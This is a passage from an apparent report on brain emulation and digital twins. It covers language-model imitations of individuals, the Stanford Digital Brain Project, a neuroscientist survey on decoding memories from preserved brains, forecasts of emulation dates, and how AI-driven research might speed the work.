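### Imitating someone in conversation

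Guo and colleagues built several imitations of their volunteer from the ten years of messages. Seven friends and five strangers then ranked replies to the same questions by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked one of the imitations significantly higher than the real replies. The friends most often ranked the real replies first. Adding older messages stopped improving the imitation after about eight years' worth, perhaps because the volunteer had changed.

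*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a program built from ten years of one researcher's messages. People who knew the researcher chatted live with two hidden players and guessed which one was the researcher. They chose the program over a friend impersonating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and the actual researcher over the program in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance.

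Rounds lasted ten minutes at most, and players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The topic was set partly to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which would have made the game too easy. This restriction makes sense in a test of conversational style, but it also excludes the kind of question that, according to the diary argument, the program would fail to answer.

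### Models that predict brain activity

Other digital twins learn from brain activity instead of words. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a model of a mouse's visual cortex that remains usable after the mouse dies, so scientists can run millions of experiments on essentially the same animal. The model covers the visual system's responses but not the mouse's memories.

Stanford University announced a much more ambitious version for humans on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, and train an AI model on it. Private donors are paying, and Stanford would not say how much. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*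 that nine days after the announcement, the team was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit participants.

The project will use two kinds of scanner because neither can precisely measure both where and when brain activity occurs. A powerful MRI scanner locates activity to within about a millimetre but is too slow to follow its timing. A wearable helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields follows activity to the millisecond but locates it poorly. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that a model that must match both kinds of recording, along with people's behaviour, will show activity in finer detail than either scanner can. The institute hopes this detail will rival that of recordings made inside the brain.

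The Transmitter reported that questions remained about whether the project was feasible and scientifically useful. The scanner's resolution is a serious problem for copying a person. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains thousands of neurons, and many different patterns of activity among them could produce the same signal. A model could fill in the missing detail from what brains have in common, but that wouldn't reveal a person's private memories. The project is also making a twin of the human brain in general, by training one model on many people. The institute mentions differences between patients only as a longer-term use.

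Neuroscientists also disagree about what they can learn from such models. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a November 2026 debate between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether a model that predicts brain activity can help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation has to include the body. The algorithmic route needs an explanation to find its general algorithm, but good predictions might be enough to fit that algorithm to a person.

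### What matching answers shows

A model can give the same answer as a person for a different reason. Park and colleagues describe a participant who mentions in an interview that they are a student. If the model is asked whether this person has a supervisor at work, it can infer that a full-time student probably has no job, whereas the participant already knows the answer. A match like this shows that the interview contained useful information about the person, but not that the model works like the person's mind.

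Some of the twins' mistakes support the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the people they imitated did not. The twins also strongly preferred default options in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one. They had probably picked up the classic result from their training data, although *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cautions that outsiders can't check what commercial models were trained on. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models predicting people's personality scores often stayed close to what is typical of the population. This keeps the average error low, even though it doesn't capture any particular person.

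People changed about a fifth of their own survey answers within two weeks, so perfect agreement would be the wrong goal. Brunet proposes that a copy should instead match the range of responses a person might give and how likely each one is. This standard is better but hard to test, because a person put in the same situation a hundred times would remember the earlier attempts.

### A good general model and modest data

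Optimists about reconstruction can reply that people are alike in most ways, so a good general model might need only modest data about each person. A researcher writing in UCSF Magazine's *Building a Silicon Brain* hopes for something similar in devices that restore speech or movement. A network trained on neural data from many people might work for a new patient from the first day, without the long calibration such devices need now.

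The interview study gives this reply some support. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. So about 24 minutes of conversation produced roughly three-quarters of the accuracy gain that the full two hours produced over demographic facts alone. A correct algorithm of the mind might do better, because it would rule out many of the personalities and memories that a language model has to treat as possible. If the person were alive, the builders could also ask them about whatever the model left most uncertain.

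But the same result suggests that more conversation of this kind brings little further improvement. Even with the full interview, the model fell ten percentage points short of people's own consistency. The model may have used the transcripts poorly, or the transcripts may have lacked the necessary information.

The reply is most convincing for opinions and temperament, which vary in ways that many people share, and much weaker for memories. Data about other people's childhoods can help a model predict that someone had a favourite teacher, but not what the teacher said on the last day of school. A reconstruction wouldn't have to be perfect, since people misremember such things too, but a person's mistaken memory usually comes from something that happened, while the model's version of the conversation would be entirely invented.

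## Forecasts, expert surveys and which route would come first

The copying route works only if a preserved brain still contains the person's memories in a readable form. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 to find out how many believe this. Thirty-three had published research related to engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The other 279 came from the programmes of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

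### What the neuroscientists said

About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than finer molecular detail. Only 46 per cent agreed that, with much better science, somebody could recover at least one specific memory, such as a route through a maze, from a static picture of a whole brain that included its molecules, and 32 per cent disagreed.

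Almost half of the respondents thought that reading a memory might also require recordings of brain activity. This is compatible with the memory being stored in the synapses, because it could still be impossible to decode without watching the neurons fire. A majority thought that reading a memory would, in at least some cases, require knowing the types and positions of individual molecules, which is more detail than an ordinary connectome contains.

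The researchers then asked for probabilities. They told respondents to assume that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had worked perfectly.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Would the preserved brain hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could someone in theory build an emulation with the animal's long-term memories from its brain structure and recordings of other animals of its species? | 40% |
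| Could they do so with recordings from the same animal's brain cells as well? | 62% |

The rise from 40 to 62 per cent suggests that many neuroscientists doubt that inferring function from structure will be good enough by itself. A person who died without such recordings would have only the 40 per cent chance.

Answers to that question clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so relatively few people gave an answer near the median of 41 per cent. The median was 30 per cent among the engram researchers and 50 per cent in the conference group, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be due to chance.

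Only 12 per cent of the engram researchers and 7 per cent of the conference group replied, and about a quarter of those didn't finish. The invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so uploading enthusiasts are less likely to have volunteered in large numbers. Still, the results may not represent neuroscientists as a whole.

The wording also sets a low bar, since "at least some" memories could mean a single password and "in theory" excludes any question of cost. So the survey is good evidence that neuroscientists take the idea of copying memories from a dead brain seriously but have reached no consensus on it. The 41 per cent figure is not the probability that a brain now in storage will ever remember anything.

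### Dates and budgets

The same respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human. Their median for a human was 2125. This date is approximate because they had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 to 2150.

Schons expects much faster progress. A good emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva could take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that succeeded, a convincing mouse model might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says that costs could be ten times higher, the mouse model could take ten years longer, and the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay it to nearly 2100.

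The human budget is hard to reconcile with Schons's estimate of about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone. The estimate assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage, so the lower figure is plausible only if scanning gets much cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a mouse map would cost $70 million and a human map $86 billion, so a human budget of "tens of billions" would still be tight once modelling is added.

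In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research centre in Seattle, also described human emulation as "a few decades away" and fly and zebrafish emulation as three to eight years away. These estimates don't independently support Schons's dates, because the institute was presenting the *State of Brain Emulation* survey, which Schons led and Anton Arkhipov, an institute scientist, co-wrote.

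The boldest date comes from Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly. In March 2026 it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* reported the same aim and called the timeline ambitious. Eon's own announcement and technical post that month gave no date for emulating a mouse brain.

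| Forecast | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median (10% to 90% confidence) | Worm: 2045 (2035–2055) | 2065 (2045–2095) | 2125 (2075–2200) |
| Schons | Fly or zebrafish: about 2029–2034 | 2030s, or ten years later | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
| Allen Institute | Fly or zebrafish: about 2029–2034 | No date | A few decades |
| Eon Systems, as The Decoder reported | Claimed a fly in 2026 | About March 2028 | Long-term goal |

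Eon's date is very hard to believe if the simulated mouse is to be built from a complete map of a real mouse's wiring. The US National Institutes of Health is funding work to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. MIT's McGovern Institute cites an estimate of 10 to 15 years for the whole map. Eon could announce something sooner by using a partial map and filling in the missing wiring statistically, as earlier mouse models did.

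The definition of an emulation therefore matters as much as the date. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) reports that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had privately advised Eon not to say it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence. If Eon judged a mouse emulation by the standard it used for the fly, it could meet its deadline without resolving much about whether a mouse's brain can be emulated.

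Eon's chief executive, Andregg, is more cautious about uploading people. Mindplex quotes Andregg as saying that uploading is "still years out" and that the date for a human brain depends on funding. Andregg considers scanning a known engineering problem and modelling neurons the biggest uncertainty.

### A generic brain or a particular person

The gap between the late 2040s and 2125 arises partly because the estimates are for different things. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the particular brain it came from. Schons forecasts a generic human brain, without any individual's memories or personality, because modellers will almost certainly have to combine data from many people. Schons gives no date for copying a particular person and considers that even more speculative.

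Sandberg and Bostrom likewise rank copying a particular brain as a higher level of success than copying a generic one. Modellers of a generic brain can replace a damaged region in one scan with the same region from another brain, but in a copy of a particular person this would lose whatever that person had stored there. Copying a person therefore requires a nearly complete scan of one brain. It also requires rules for inferring function from structure that work on brains whose activity nobody has recorded.

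Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing whether such copying works by training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still has the trained response. The first attempt could use a snail or an insect. If its emulation showed the trained response and emulations of untrained animals did not, that would be much better evidence for the copying route than a virtual mouse that walked and ate convincingly.

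### Whether copying needs understanding

The dispute over which route would come first is mostly about how much researchers must understand about the brain to copy it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that emulation depends less on theoretical insight than on technology, such as microscopes, image processing and computers. On this view, copying could succeed before anyone found the algorithm of consciousness, and its progress is easier to foresee because engineers can already describe the machines it requires.

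Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and the Allen Institute, argued the opposite with Mark Greaves in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They pointed out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because one also has to know how the parts work together. They thought the same was true of neurons, and that past attempts to simulate nervous systems had all required knowing a lot about what the neurons were for. They also expected understanding to come slowly, because each discovery about the brain tends to reveal more complexity.

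The neuroscientist Kenneth Miller was similarly pessimistic in *The New York Times* in 2015, though for a different reason. He accepted that uploading might be possible in principle, in the very distant future, but argued that it would require far more structural detail than current methods could probably preserve. Having to measure that much detail would delay a copy even if Bostrom were right that nobody needs a theory of the mind to make one. Steven Byrnes, by contrast, is optimistic about understanding the brain and expects people to work out its algorithms before anyone runs a faithful copy.

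The two sides are closer than they seem, because "understanding the brain" can mean knowing how a neuron responds to its inputs or knowing what a whole circuit is for. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that copying a brain requires the first kind of knowledge and some of the second, but they deny that it requires a full explanation of intelligence or consciousness.

The fly models support this middle position. Shiu's model made good predictions from little more than wiring, which is more than one would expect from Allen's argument. But Minnick and colleagues needed biologists' measurements of normal activity to tell that their model's learning centre was overactive.

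People copying a brain will need this sort of knowledge mainly to find mistakes. If every part were copied perfectly, the whole would work whether or not anyone understood it. But with thousands of small errors, the first human emulation might have seizures or produce only noise, and its builders would have to work out which of several hundred brain regions was at fault. They could do this by comparing each region's activity with what is normal for that region, without knowing why normal activity gives rise to a mind. So Allen is probably right that a good deal of understanding must come before a working copy, but it doesn't have to include the algorithm of consciousness.

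### How each route could speed the other

A working emulation would be very useful to researchers looking for the brain's algorithms. They could record every neuron, disable any combination of them, and restart the same brain from the same moment. They could also remove one kind of detail at a time to see whether a memory survived. Even Andregg, whose company is committed to copying, lists the discovery of "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" among the purposes of emulation.

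This help would begin long before anyone emulated a person. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that even a complete list of a brain's parts would change neuroscience much as genomics changed cell biology. But in the microprocessor experiment, perfect access to every transistor didn't reveal how the chip worked. An emulation would make theories much easier to test, but researchers would still have to come up with them.

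Progress on algorithms would in turn help those trying to copy the brain. If theorists found that memories depended only on whether a synapse was large or small, a scan would not need to measure its exact size. If they worked out what a region computed, modellers could use that to fill in values the scan had missed, or replace the region with a program that needed much less computing power. Each replacement would move the copy closer to the algorithmic route, and the first successful machine might well combine the two.

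The same exchange makes it hard to pursue only one route. Bostrom worried that research towards emulation might produce brain-inspired AI first, because partial knowledge of the brain could be enough to build a useful machine well before it was enough to make a faithful copy. Such a machine would show that parts of the brain's method are useful, but it would not reproduce anyone's mind.

### What automated research could shorten

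None of the dates in the table takes into account AI systems that do most of the research. If such systems arrive before the late 2040s, which looks likely at the present pace, human brain emulation will probably come after human-level AI and partly because of it.

Schons considers this possibility and doubts it would change the dates as much as people might expect. AI can greatly speed up some steps, but emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. Expensive equipment and laboratory skills that take years to learn add to the delay.

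The distinction between digital and physical work gives a rough idea of what would remain:

| Work that AI could greatly shorten | Work that would still take time |
|---|---|
| Tracing and proofreading neurons | Fixing, expanding and staining tissue |
| Writing and fitting neuron models | Growing neurons and raising animals for experiments |
| Choosing the most informative experiments | Watching how synapses change over weeks or months |
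| Designing microscopes and robots | Manufacturing them and scanning the brain |

The first column includes proofreading, by far the largest expense in Wellcome's estimate for a mouse. Automated research could therefore make emulation much cheaper, even if emulation remained slow to achieve.

Even with human-level AI and unlimited money, a human emulation would probably take at least another year. Researchers would first need better measurements of how human neurons respond and change, and neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to develop working synapses. They would then have to scan and emulate whole mice to find out what they had failed to measure, and each attempt might take two months. Only then would it make sense to destroy a human brain in order to scan it. The chemical preparation alone would take several weeks, and finishing the scan in a month instead of a year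 would require 192,000 microscopes instead of 16,000.

If accurate simulations of molecules replaced most of the experiments and every stage worked the first time, the process might take six months. That seems unlikely for something nobody has done before. The update rules would be especially slow to check, because an error in how a mouse learns might not show up until the mouse was old. Researchers could run the emulated mouse faster than real time, but they would still have to wait for the living mice used for comparison to age.

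In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that more money could easily increase scanning and computing capacity but would do less to fill gaps in neuroscience. Automated research could reverse this by producing ideas faster than factories and laboratories could build and test them. The algorithmic route would then gain more at first, since much of its work is proposing procedures and testing them against existing data. An AI system could try far more candidate algorithms than a person, though the proofs about reverse-engineering apply to its search too.

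Even if researchers found the general algorithm years before anyone copied a human brain, they would probably still need a detailed brain scan to reproduce a particular person.
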